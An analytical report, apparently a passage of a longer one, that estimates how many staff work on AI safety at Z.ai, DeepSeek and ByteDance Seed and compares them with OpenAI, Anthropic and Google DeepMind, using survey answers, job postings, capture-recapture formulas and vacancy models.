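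Z.ai's answers in the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions cover different groups, so the drop of half or more between them doesn't show that it cut its safety staff. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute printed Z.ai's figure of "20~30" for its evaluation, safety and post-training teams combined. Post-training is the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. Many people in the post-training team probably weren't working mainly on safety, and the evaluation team may have tested ability more than safety. Z.ai declined to describe what the three teams did.

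In 2026, Z.ai listed only its Safety Center, with "10+" technical staff. Their work included preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its limits), building classifiers that detect harmful content, and running an online safety controller. This work belongs in the middle count. Z.ai described it as immediate product safety and listed no team for longer-term research, so its answer gives no figure for the narrow count. The answer also leaves out any safety staff in the post-training and evaluation teams.

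Ten is therefore a sensible low figure for Z.ai's middle count in mid-2026. Thirty is a possible high figure if the three teams have stayed the same size, but they may have grown, and "10+" has no upper limit. Ten people are 1.1 per cent of 883 employees, and thirty are 3.4 per cent. Both shares would be lower if Z.ai's total staff has grown since that count.

Z.ai's answers also come with no outside check, and at least one changed in a way that is hard to explain. In both 2025 editions, Z.ai chose the option saying it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. In 2026, it chose the option saying it had not yet published an official one. The company may have misunderstood the earlier question or changed its mind about what counted as a framework. Either way, the change is a reason for caution about the staff figures from the same questionnaire.

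A missing answer is even harder to interpret. In July 2025, xAI reported three people on a team of AI safety engineers and one in product safety. A year later, after xAI had stopped replying, the index's reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. They may have been right, but they had less information than before. DeepSeek has never replied, so nobody can tell from the survey whether it has no safety team or doesn't want to discuss one.

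In Summer 2026, DeepSeek received an F, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. These grades can't replace the missing staff numbers, because none of the index's 37 indicators is the number of safety staff. One indicator is whether the company took part in the survey, so a company that has a large safety team but publishes little could get a worse grade than one that has a small team but answers every question. The index didn't include ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu.

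## Combining the evidence into a range

Job advertisements, papers, news reports and filings measure different things, so they should be used to build a range with a floor, a best estimate and a ceiling rather than averaged. All three figures should refer to the same count (narrow, middle or broad) and the same date.

The low end of the range is the number of identifiable people who worked at the company on that date and whose main job is of the kind being counted. Someone who appears on a staff page, two papers and a news report still counts once. Vacancies don't count, because a team with open roles may not exist yet (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*).

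The ceiling for each count is the size of the units where safety staff could work. DeepSeek's V3 contributor list, from December 2024, has 150 people under research and engineering, which is the ceiling for the narrow count. Including data annotators gives a ceiling of 180 for the middle count, and including business and compliance staff as well gives 197, the whole list, for the broad count. These ceilings are far above any likely safety headcount, and they would be too low only if DeepSeek had left safety staff off the list.

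The best estimate has to allow for people nobody can identify, either by using the formula for turning vacancies into staff numbers or by comparing two lists of names. If neither works, it is better to leave the best estimate blank than to use the midpoint of the range. For example, a floor of 1 and a ceiling of 600 have a midpoint of about 300, but that doesn't make 300 likely.

### Two overlapping lists

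Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two lists of a company's safety staff. If the first list has n1 people, the second has n2, and m people are on both, the estimated total is:

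N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

In an invented example, 12 people qualify as safety staff because of their papers, and nine describe a safety job at the company on their professional profiles. Four are on both lists, so the estimated total, N, is 13 × 10 / 5 − 1 = 25. The lists have 17 different names, so about eight people are on neither. If all 17 still work at the company, the floor is 17 and the best estimate is 25.

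A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Four of the nine people on the second list are also on the first, so the first list seems to include four-ninths of the staff. It has 12 people, which implies a total of 27. This method tends to overestimate the total when the lists are short. The 1s added in the formula, known as the Chapman estimator, correct for that.

Both lists must contain only safety staff. A model's full contributor list can't be the second list, because most contributors do other work. If 5 of the 12 authors were among 200 contributors to a model, the formula would give a safety team of more than 430 people.

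The formula also depends on several assumptions. Tyers, who wrote a version of it for the statistical software R, lists them in terms of animals. Applied to staff, they are:

- Nobody joins or leaves the team between the two lists.
- Everyone has the same chance of being on at least one of the lists.
- Being on the first list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the second.
- Anyone on both lists is recognisable as the same person.

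The second and third assumptions often fail for safety teams, because well-known people are more likely to be on both lists. Suppose a team of 40 has 10 prominent researchers, each with an 80 per cent chance of being on either list, and 30 colleagues, each with a 10 per cent chance. Each list would then have about 11 names, with six or seven people on both. The formula would give a total of about 18, less than half the true number, because the overlap of prominent people makes the lists look almost complete.

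Only one of the lists needs to give everyone an equal chance of appearing on it. A list of authors that favours prominent people would distort the estimate much less if the second list came from a source such as a staff directory that included junior and senior people alike.

The total will instead be too high if one list comes from research papers and the other from talks by product engineers, because few people will be on both even if the team is small.

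The two lists can't show whether either problem is present. *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance* (Chen) deals with this by choosing values for what the data can't supply and calculating the total for each. For the invented lists of 12 and 9, suppose people on the first list are k times as likely to be on the second as colleagues who aren't on the first. By the simpler method, the total is then 12 + 15k, which is 27 if k is 1 and 42 if k is 2. Safety researchers who publish probably also have more detailed profiles, so the total is more likely to be above 25 than below it.

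A third list can help. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes models that allow for links between lists, especially when there are several lists. But three lists divide the known names into seven groups, such as people on the first and third lists only. With about 20 names, several groups would have only one or two people, too few to show much about how the lists are related.

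Staff turnover makes the estimate too high. Suppose a team always has 20 people, each list includes half of them, and a quarter of the team leaves and is replaced between the two lists. Fewer people will then be on both lists, and the formula will give about 24 instead of 19. Using lists from the same few months reduces this error. If one list has to be older, anyone who has since left should come off it first.

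Student interns distort the estimate in a similar way. They often co-author papers but may not appear on staff pages or describe themselves as employees. If three of the 12 authors are interns who could not have been on the second list, removing them lowers the estimate from 25 to 19. Counting interns as staff requires two lists that could both include them.

With lists this short, missing one of the four shared names raises the estimate from 25 to about 32, while wrongly matching two people who have the same name lowers it to about 21. Chance has an even larger effect. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 13 to 37, but the low end is less than the 17 different people already on the lists. According to *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, such margins often perform poorly with small samples. Reporting the total as "about 25, possibly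 over 40" is therefore safer than relying on the calculated margin.

### What a lack of safety advertisements shows

A company with no open safety jobs may have no safety team, or it may have a team with no vacancies that day. The vacancy formula can help judge the second possibility. A team of H people has on average H × T × (g + a) open posts, where T is the time a post stays open in years, g is yearly growth and a is yearly departures. If posts open at random, the chance of seeing none is:

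P = e^(−H × T × (g + a))

The table uses invented values of 0.25 for T and 0.4 for g + a, so a team averages one open post for every ten people.

| People on the team | Chance of seeing no posts if the company advertises all of them | Chance if it advertises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 78% |
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% |

A search that finds no job advertisements is therefore weak evidence against a team of 10, but much stronger evidence against a team of 30, provided the company advertises every post. If it fills half its posts through transfers or personal contacts, a team of 30 will have no advertisements 22 per cent of the time.

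The 5 per cent in the table is the chance of finding no advertisements if the team has 30 people. The chance that the team has 30 people is a different figure, which also depends on other evidence. If teams of 10 and 30 had seemed equally likely before the search, finding no advertisements would make the team of 10 about seven times as likely as the team of 30.

Repeating the search a week later adds little, because most posts will still be open. Searches six months apart are more informative. A team of 10 would have no advertisements on either date about 14 per cent of the time.

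The calculation works badly for companies that recruit in rounds. According to *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (姜, 2026), DeepSeek opened its June round on the evening of the 25th, so a search of Epoch AI's snapshot from two days earlier could miss safety jobs in that round.

The number of vacancies found also depends on where one searches. *下一代AI人才需求是什麼？*, an article from the Taiwanese outlet UDN (聯合新聞網), reports that the recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin showed 121 open DeepSeek jobs around the time that Epoch AI found 47 on the company's careers site. Some of the 121 may have been duplicates or old advertisements, but anyone who checked only the careers site could have missed more than half the vacancies. 凤凰网's *知情人士：DeepSeek大举扩充团队，梁文锋长期在北京租房住* (2026) reports that Cui Tianyi, who leads the DeepSeek team that builds software for running agents, advertised the September engineering jobs on social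 media.

Some job advertisements that don't mention safety could still lead to safety jobs. One of DeepSeek's June posts was for "AI cross-disciplinary technical talent" (AI跨界技術人才) and required no particular field of study. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek展開大規模招聘，擬將所有部門人手擴充至少一倍* (2026) says that DeepSeek would match each applicant with the most suitable research or engineering team. If DeepSeek had an alignment team, that team could have hired through this advertisement.

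### Ranges for Seed and DeepSeek

ByteDance Seed has announced a safety department, while DeepSeek has said little about its safety staff. The public evidence supports these ranges:

| Unit and date | Count | Floor | Best estimate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Seed, mid-November 2026 | Narrow, middle and broad | 1 | Blank | Blank |
| DeepSeek, early December 2026 | Narrow and middle | 0 | Blank | About 600 |
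| DeepSeek, early December 2026 | Broad | 1 | Blank | About 600 |

#### ByteDance Seed

Seed's floor is one because Yan Lin, the head of the Alignment & Preparedness department, is the only member named in public reports. The department covers both alignment and severe risks, so Yan Lin belongs in all three counts. The true number is certainly higher, since other staff were due to transfer.

The easiest way to raise the lower bound is to check which of the 12 people who wrote the two papers listed on the Responsible AI team's page are still at Seed and now work mainly on safety.

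These papers also show how easy it is to misuse the overlapping-lists formula. Three of the 12 authors appear on both papers, so treating the papers as two lists gives a total of 12 to 17, depending on how many authors each paper has. This is at most a rough guess at how many Responsible AI researchers worked on that kind of project in 2025. The papers aren't lists of safety staff, and the result is too low because colleagues tend to write papers together.

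Seed's target of ten recruits doesn't give a best estimate either. The small target and the short author lists make a department of a few dozen people seem more likely than one of several hundred, but that is a guess, so the best estimate should stay blank.

There is also no good source for a ceiling. The unclear 2025 figure of "perhaps" more than 300 regular employees sets no upper limit. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力* gives an outside estimate of 2,000 people for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. That count could include product staff from other parts of ByteDance and leave out Seed researchers who work on robots or science. Even if it included all of Seed's safety staff, a ceiling of 2,000 would be consistent with either a small safety department or a very large one.

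The most useful new fact would be the department's total staff on a given date, including the people who transferred. It would show whether the department has 15 people or 150. It would also give a reasonable ceiling for the narrow count, because Seed's alignment and severe-risk work should now be mostly in that department. Estimating the middle count would still require searching Seed's other teams.

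#### DeepSeek

The best recent evidence on DeepSeek is a summary of its risk policy, which the company published on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, among others.

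DeepSeek must have at least one person on a team called 安全 (*anquan*), which could work on model safety or cybersecurity. DeepSeek's main business is AI, so even a security engineer there probably protects AI products and belongs in the broad count. The floor for the broad count is therefore one. It is not seven, because most of those seven people probably have other main jobs. The floors for the narrow and middle counts stay at zero, which means only that nobody has identified an employee who fits them.

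The policy makes it more likely that DeepSeek has people who belong in the narrow count. Before DeepSeek releases a model's weights (the files that let others run it), it has to test the model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must run these tests without the guardrails of its own service, because those don't come with the weights. But the testers could be engineers who spend a few weeks on this before each release, or an outside organisation.

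DeepSeek's January 2024 contributor list puts seven people in a compliance group. Adding them to the minimum for the broad count would require checking that they still work there and what they do.

DeepSeek's ceiling depends on its total staff, and the sources disagree on that number. In June 2026 a person close to the company told 姜 that it had never had more than 200 people, over half of them working on algorithms. Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application* cites a Chinese report that the total had passed 300 by the release of V4 two months earlier. One source may have counted interns and the other not, or the person close to DeepSeek may have had an old figure in mind. DeepSeek didn't give its headcount when it announced its plan to double in size, according to Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva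 financiación*.

The higher total is the safer choice for a ceiling, which also has to allow for growth since April. In late October, people familiar with DeepSeek told 凤凰网 that it was expanding fast, and one said that its plans for investors included a much larger team. If DeepSeek had 300 people in April and had already doubled by December, it would have about 600. An unconfirmed total makes a poor denominator, but it can serve as a ceiling because a range whose ceiling is too high still includes the true number. The 600 is provisional because DeepSeek said it would "at least" double.

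Public sources don't provide enough evidence for a best estimate, because they contain neither two lists of DeepSeek's safety staff nor a count of its safety vacancies.

Reading the job descriptions in Epoch AI's June snapshot could lower the upper limit considerably. Suppose none of the 47 postings is for a safety job. The Strategist's figures imply that DeepSeek's staff grew by roughly 30 per cent a year. If another 20 per cent left and were replaced each year (an invented figure), and posts stayed open for three months, a safety team of 24 would have no open posts about 5 per cent of the time. If the careers site showed only 47 of 121 real vacancies, a team of about 62 would have the same chance of showing no open posts. Finding no safety jobs would therefore make a team of several hundred in June very unlikely, but would not rule out one of 20 or 30.

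Knowing the size and duties of the *anquan* team represented on DeepSeek's ethics committee would narrow the company's range most. If the team has eight people who test models and train refusals, the floor for the middle count rises from zero to eight, and eight is also a sensible first estimate. If it has eight network engineers, only the floor for the broad count rises.

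## Comparing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish safety headcounts either. They name some of their safety teams, but outsiders have to estimate how many people work on them. A fair comparison with Chinese developers needs the same kind of count, similar dates and similar sources, but most pairs of companies lack at least one of these.

### An outside count from March 2026

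The most recent estimate covering all three companies comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). The companies had declined to give staff figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who worked full-time on safety.

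Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which carries the full text of the column, gives a separate figure for only one company, Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119. That leaves 254 across the other three companies, which is the most Glass.ai could have found at either OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

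Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary of the column, puts the number of people working on safety at about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. Subtracting these from the total would leave about 50 for Google DeepMind. But neither figure is in the column, and Mentat names no source for them. The subtraction is valid only if they come from the same count as the total.

Glass.ai counted as safety staff people who align models with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from harming users' mental health. It also included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Those participants are often outsiders, whom the narrow, middle and broad counts all exclude. The column doesn't mention content reviewers or compliance officers. The 119 is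 therefore closest to a middle count with some security staff and a few outsiders added.

All three companies told Olson that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The companies have an interest in a higher number, but their objection is plausible because an online search can miss anyone who doesn't describe their work in public.

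Anthropic's later changes show how much a count of safety staff depends on the definition used. In August 2026 the company said that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. A narrow count would include none of them. A broad count would include the security and privacy engineers if they work on AI products, but might exclude engineers who only keep the service running. If all 150 qualified and Glass.ai had counted none of them, Anthropic's total would rise from 119 to 269, even if the company had hired no alignment researchers.

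### How many people work at each company

Anthropic's total staff has grown so quickly that a few months make a large difference. The company had around 3,000 employees according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a leadership chart last updated on 18 May 2026 by the technology news site The Information. By 30 September it had about 5,300, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a piece in the newsletter thezvi that cites the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale.

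Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months, which allows a check on the second figure. Dividing the $35 billion of revenue that thezvi reports for the same period by $6.6 million gives about 5,300 people. The check rules out a copying error, but it isn't independent evidence because all these numbers come from the same prospectus.

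Glass.ai found 119 people working on safety at Anthropic in March, which is 4.0 per cent of 3,000 employees or 2.2 per cent of 5,300. The first share is the better estimate because its two numbers are only about two months apart. The second divides the March count by a September workforce, which assumes that nobody who joined in between works on safety.

Olson puts Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000. The best available figure for OpenAI is for a planned expansion. Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) refers to an "8,000-employee expansion", which could mean expanding to 8,000 people or adding 8,000. Mentat says OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff during 2026, and all four companies together had only a little over 11,000 people in March, so the 8,000 must be the planned total. That implies OpenAI had slightly more than 4,000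 employees before the expansion.

The share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety could fall during such an expansion even if nobody left its safety teams. According to Intelligibberish, the new jobs include salespeople, product managers and infrastructure engineers. If OpenAI had 160 safety staff throughout, their share would fall from 4 per cent of 4,000 employees to 2 per cent of 8,000.

### A narrower estimate

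An independent census of the AI safety field from September 2025 is closer to a narrow count. It lists 15 full-time equivalents in technical safety at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. The compiler estimated the numbers partly from research agendas and publications, and aimed to include only teams working full-time on advancing technical safety or on interpretability.

These numbers are probably too low. Some readers of the census were surprised by how small the numbers were, and the compiler agreed that fast growth at Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have caused an undercount. In its 2026 response to the AI Safety Index survey, OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects. Fifteen people would average fewer than two for each, although OpenAI may have added staff after the census and some of the eight may do work that the narrow count excludes.

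Anthropic has 40 people in the census and 119 in Glass.ai's data six months later. New staff could explain some of the difference, but the definitions differ too much to conclude that Anthropic tripled its safety team.

The census also shows that most technical safety staff work outside these three companies. It lists about 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety at 68 organisations, including universities and non-profit groups, and only 85 of them are at the three companies. Glass.ai counted safety staff at only four companies, but the title of Intelligibberish's post calls them "every AI safety researcher".

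### Reorganisations and departures

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times, so older team sizes are poor evidence of how many people work on safety there now. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and both leaders left. Some of the team's members may have moved to other safety teams at OpenAI.

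OpenAI's Preparedness team, created in 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks, is hard to count for the same reason as the safety staff in Chinese compliance departments. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that when the team's head stepped down in spring 2025, a spokesperson said several teams now shared its work, including teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. A count of only the people on a team called Preparedness would have fallen, even if the amount of work had not. By 2026 OpenAI was again listing preparedness among its safety subteams and projects.

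OpenAI had also put safety decisions under a Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leaders serve for one year. Its members, like those of the ethics committees at Chinese companies, shouldn't count as safety staff unless safety is their main job.

Departures also make these counts out of date. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026, a month before Olson's column. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that in October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Losing three researchers would reduce a count of 200 by 1.5%, but the census count of 15 by a fifth.

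### Applying one rule to job postings

Job postings allow a more even comparison, because anyone can collect them the same way for every company. Denain and Hutcheson studied the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of the roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, after growing sharply over the previous year. They did not report safety as a separate category.

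The study does allow a rough upper limit on OpenAI's vacancies for safety researchers. OpenAI had 21 open roles for designing chips, which were 3 per cent of its total, so it had about 700 open roles. Research jobs were 7 per cent of the total, or about 49. Because the percentages are rounded, the true number could be from about 40 to just over 60. If the study classed alignment jobs as research, OpenAI had at most about 60 vacancies for alignment researchers, and probably far fewer, since most AI research isn't about safety. Jobs testing models for harmful output could be in other categories.

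Wu and colleagues also have data that could support a direct comparison. They used technical job postings from ten American and Chinese companies, all collected on 23 June 2026, to compare how much experience employers wanted. A researcher with those postings could read the duties and apply the same rules to both countries, but would need to add postings from the parent companies of Seed, Qwen and Google DeepMind.

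#### Two similar advertisements

The duties in OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment* include designing tests of whether models follow human intentions, studying how alignment changes as models get more computing power and data, and finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. Under the rule, the job clearly belongs in the narrow count, as does the one in ByteDance's advertisement for Alignment & Preparedness researchers.

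ByteDance and OpenAI each had one advertisement for alignment staff. ByteDance wanted ten researchers, while OpenAI wanted an unspecified number of "research engineers and research scientists" for San Francisco or possibly London. The number of advertisements therefore can't show which company planned to hire more alignment staff, let alone which already had more.

#### Converting vacancies into staff

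Google DeepMind had six open postings in "Safety & Alignment", according to *What frontier AI labs*, an undated web page that was online in June 2026. By the page's count, these six and 20 other research jobs made up 39 per cent of the company's vacancies, which implies a total of about 67, with 9 per cent in safety. This is weak evidence, because the page is anonymous and the category may not match any of the three counts.

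If each job stays open for a hypothetical three months, the earlier formula gives a team of 80 for six vacancies when growth and departures add up to 30% of the team a year, but a team of 16 when they add up to 150%. Comparing vacancies is therefore reliable only if the companies grow at similar rates.

Anthropic and DeepSeek clearly grew at different rates. Anthropic went from 3,000 to 5,300 people between May and September, equivalent to a yearly growth rate, g, of about 1.5 if the first figure was up to date. DeepSeek's rate was roughly 0.3 before its 2026 expansion. If each company loses a fifth of its staff a year and has ten safety vacancies that stay open for three months, the formula gives a safety team of about 24 at Anthropic and 80 at DeepSeek, even though they have the same number of vacancies. The turnover and vacancy figures are invented for illustration. A fair comparison would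 also have to add the Chinese labs' yearly graduate intake separately.

Trends in job postings are also hard to convert into staff numbers. In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, chooses which jobs to list on its board, so its choices could affect the trend. OpenAI could also have posted fewer jobs because it had already filled the roles.

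### The available figures side by side

The table puts the best available figures together. "Middle plus" means Glass.ai's mixture of middle-count staff, security staff and some outsiders.

| Company | Count | Safety staff | Share of all staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Narrow | About 15 full-time equivalents | Unknown | September 2025 | Independent census |
| OpenAI | Middle plus | No more than 254 found | Unknown | March 2026 | Calculated from Mint |
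| Anthropic | Narrow | About 40 full-time equivalents | Unknown | September 2025 | Independent census |
| Anthropic | Middle plus | 119 found | About 4% | March 2026, with total staff from May | Mint and Palazzolo |
| Google DeepMind | Narrow | About 30 full-time equivalents | About 0.8% | September 2025, with total staff from March 2026 | Independent census and Mint |
| Google DeepMind | Middle plus | No more than 254 found | No more than 6.4% | March 2026 | Calculated from Mint |
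| Z.ai | Narrow | Unknown | Unknown | | |
| Z.ai | Middle | At least 10, possibly 30 | 1.1% to 3.4% | Mid-2026, with an older staff total | Future of Life Institute survey and Stock Analysis |
| ByteDance Seed | Narrow and middle | At least 1 | Unknown | November 2026 | ByteDance email, reported by The Paper |
| DeepSeek | Narrow and middle | 0 to about 600 | Unknown | December 2026 | Upper limit from total staff |
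| Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot and MiniMax | Narrow and middle | Unknown | Unknown | | |

There is no usable broad count for any of the companies, because no source covers all of their content review, cybersecurity, data protection and compliance staff who work on AI. The limits of 254 for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most people Glass.ai could have found at each company. Both companies say it missed some, so the actual numbers could be higher.

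### Whether there is a gap

#### The narrow count

In absolute numbers, Anthropic probably has more narrow-count staff than Z.ai or DeepSeek. The census counts 40 at Anthropic, which is probably an undercount. Z.ai listed no team for longer-term safety research, and nobody has publicly identified a narrow-count employee at DeepSeek. The evidence that DeepSeek has fewer than Anthropic is weaker, because an alignment researcher there could be one of the many people listed under research and engineering.

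Seed is harder to compare. If it hires ten researchers and already has five doing similar work, it will have 15, as many as the census found at OpenAI a year earlier. That wouldn't show the two companies were equal in late 2026, since the OpenAI figure is old and probably low. Seed may also already have more than five.

A gap in the share of employees working on safety is even less certain. Google DeepMind's 30 people are about 0.8 per cent of its 4,000 employees. DeepSeek, with about 300 employees in April 2026, would have needed only three people to exceed that share. Public evidence isn't enough to distinguish a company with no alignment researchers from one with three.

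#### The middle count

The best comparison for the middle count is between Anthropic and Z.ai. Anthropic had 119 people, about 12 times Z.ai's minimum of ten and four times its possible high of 30. Much of this difference is because Anthropic had more than three times as many employees.

Anthropic and Z.ai are closer in the share of their staff who work on safety than in the number. Anthropic's share of 4.0 per cent is more than three times Z.ai's low figure of 1.1 per cent, but only slightly above its high figure of 3.4 per cent. Z.ai's high figure also equals the average Glass.ai found across the four Western companies.

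Small changes in definition could close the gap in shares or widen it. If, hypothetically, 30 of Anthropic's 119 were security staff or bug bounty participants, its middle count would fall to 89, or 3.0 per cent, which is lower than Z.ai's high figure. If Glass.ai had also missed 60 people who belong in the middle count, Anthropic's total would be 149, or 5.0 per cent. Z.ai's high figure is also doubtful, since it includes the company's whole post-training team as of late 2025.

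DeepSeek almost certainly had fewer people working on safety than Anthropic. Matching Anthropic's 119 would have taken about 40 per cent of DeepSeek's 300 employees in April 2026, which is very unlikely at a company that was mainly building models. But DeepSeek would have needed only 12 people to match Anthropic's 4 per cent share, and it could have had that many without outsiders noticing.

Differences in the rest of the workforce also distort the shares. According to Wu and colleagues, only one of DeepSeek's 47 postings in June was for a sales job, while sales made up almost a third of Anthropic's openings in March. If 30 per cent of Anthropic's 3,000 employees worked in sales (another invented figure), the 119 would be 5.7 per cent of everyone else. Dividing by total staff would then make Anthropic's share look smaller beside DeepSeek's. Z.ai was also hiring many salespeople, so this matters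 less for the comparison between Z.ai and Anthropic.

Data annotation has the opposite effect. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated jobs for human labellers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and thought that labs other than xAI tended to outsource this work or hire less visibly for it. DeepSeek listed about 30 annotators among the 197 people who worked on V3. Counting them raises DeepSeek's total and lowers its safety share, while people who do similar work for an American lab may not be its employees. It would be fairer to calculate each company's safety share from its technical staff, excluding annotators.

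#### The broad count

There is no good evidence that Western companies have larger broad counts than Chinese ones. Adding all 150 reassigned Anthropic engineers to the 119 people Glass.ai counted gives 269, or 5.1 per cent of Anthropic's staff in September 2026. ByteDance could exceed 269 if one in a hundred of TikTok's trust and safety specialists worked on AI products.

A broad count would raise the totals for large groups on both sides. Google DeepMind, like Seed, belongs to a much larger company. Google has staff who sell its Gemini models, and its lawyers and security engineers may also support those models without appearing in Google DeepMind's total. Comparing all of ByteDance with Google DeepMind alone, or all of Google with Seed alone, would therefore be unfair.

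### Fewer people, or less visible ones

A gap in the published figures could mean that Chinese companies have fewer people working on safety, or that they disclose less and put safety staff in departments where outsiders don't look.

The best evidence that Chinese developers devote fewer people to safety is Z.ai's response to the AI Safety Index. Z.ai listed only one safety team, which works on the immediate safety of its products, and it had no reason to understate the team's size. DeepSeek's small workforce also suggests fewer safety staff in absolute numbers, though not as a share of all staff. Visitors' reports that model researchers showed little interest in safety are weaker evidence.

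The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba are more likely missing because of what the companies disclose and where their safety staff work. Both are large enough to have many safety staff outside their model teams, and the survey has no answers from either company. A search like Glass.ai's could also miss more people in China than elsewhere if fewer people there describe their jobs in English or on LinkedIn.

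But Western companies are secretive too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refused to give Olson their numbers, while Z.ai gave the Future of Life Institute a minimum figure. Olson took the refusals as a sign that safety might not be the priority the companies claimed. By that reasoning, silence from Alibaba or DeepSeek would also count against them, but a company can have reasons for hiding its staffing that are unrelated to how many people work on safety.

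Anthropic and OpenAI also spread safety staff across teams, so outsiders miss some of them there as well as in China. This can explain the gap only if outsiders miss a larger proportion in China. If Glass.ai found two-thirds of Anthropic's safety staff, Anthropic would have about 180, or 6 per cent of its employees, and Z.ai would need 53 to have the same share. Z.ai's "10+" could mean 53, but a company with that many would probably have chosen a higher minimum. Otherwise, Z.ai would need about 40 more people working mainly on safety in its other teams to match Anthropic's share.

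Counting the safety jobs in Epoch AI's June 2026 snapshot would help to show whether the Chinese companies have fewer safety staff or disclose less about them. If they and their parent groups advertised safety jobs at about the same rate as the American companies, after allowing for growth and graduate recruitment, poor disclosure would become the more likely explanation. A much lower rate would suggest fewer staff, unless the Chinese companies filled most safety posts through internal transfers, as ByteDance did with part of its new department.

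## What headcount leaves out

If the Chinese developers published exact safety headcounts, readers would know how many people worked mainly on safety, but not how much those people got done or whether their work made the models safer. The amount of safety work also depends on how much computing power the staff have, whether they can delay a release, and how much outsiders and AI systems contribute.

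### Computing power

Safety researchers need chips to train and test models, so 20 people with plenty of chips can get more done than 40 people with few. Experiments also vary in how much chip time they need. Training a small model on one chip for half an hour takes 0.5 chip-hours. Testing how agents behave in long tasks by running them on 64 chips for two days takes 3,072 chip-hours, as much as 6,144 of the small experiments.

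According to AsiaOne, ByteDance Seed promised its new alignment and preparedness department computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. The Spanish translation in IT Masters Mag describes a weaker promise of resources "in keeping with" (*acordes con*) frontier-model research, which could just mean enough to run experiments on large models. The original Chinese post would be the best guide to what Seed meant.

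Even the stronger version doesn't specify whether the capacity would be comparable per person or in total. If 500 people on Seed's model teams shared 10,000 chips (invented figures), each would have 20. A safety department of 30 would get 600 chips on a per-person basis, or 10,000 if the totals were matched.

There is no public evidence yet on whether Seed has kept the promise. The department's future papers may help, because researchers sometimes state how many chips they used and for how long. Experiments on Seed's largest models would suggest that the department has real access to computing power. Experiments on only small models would be weaker evidence that it lacks that access, since researchers also choose small models to make their work easy to repeat.

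### Authority over releases

A small safety team that can delay a release may achieve more than a large one that can only give advice. The best Chinese example from 2026 is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model the company had trained to find software vulnerabilities. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would give selected security partners access first and hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its public page for the model, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

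Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of model weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* includes his comment.

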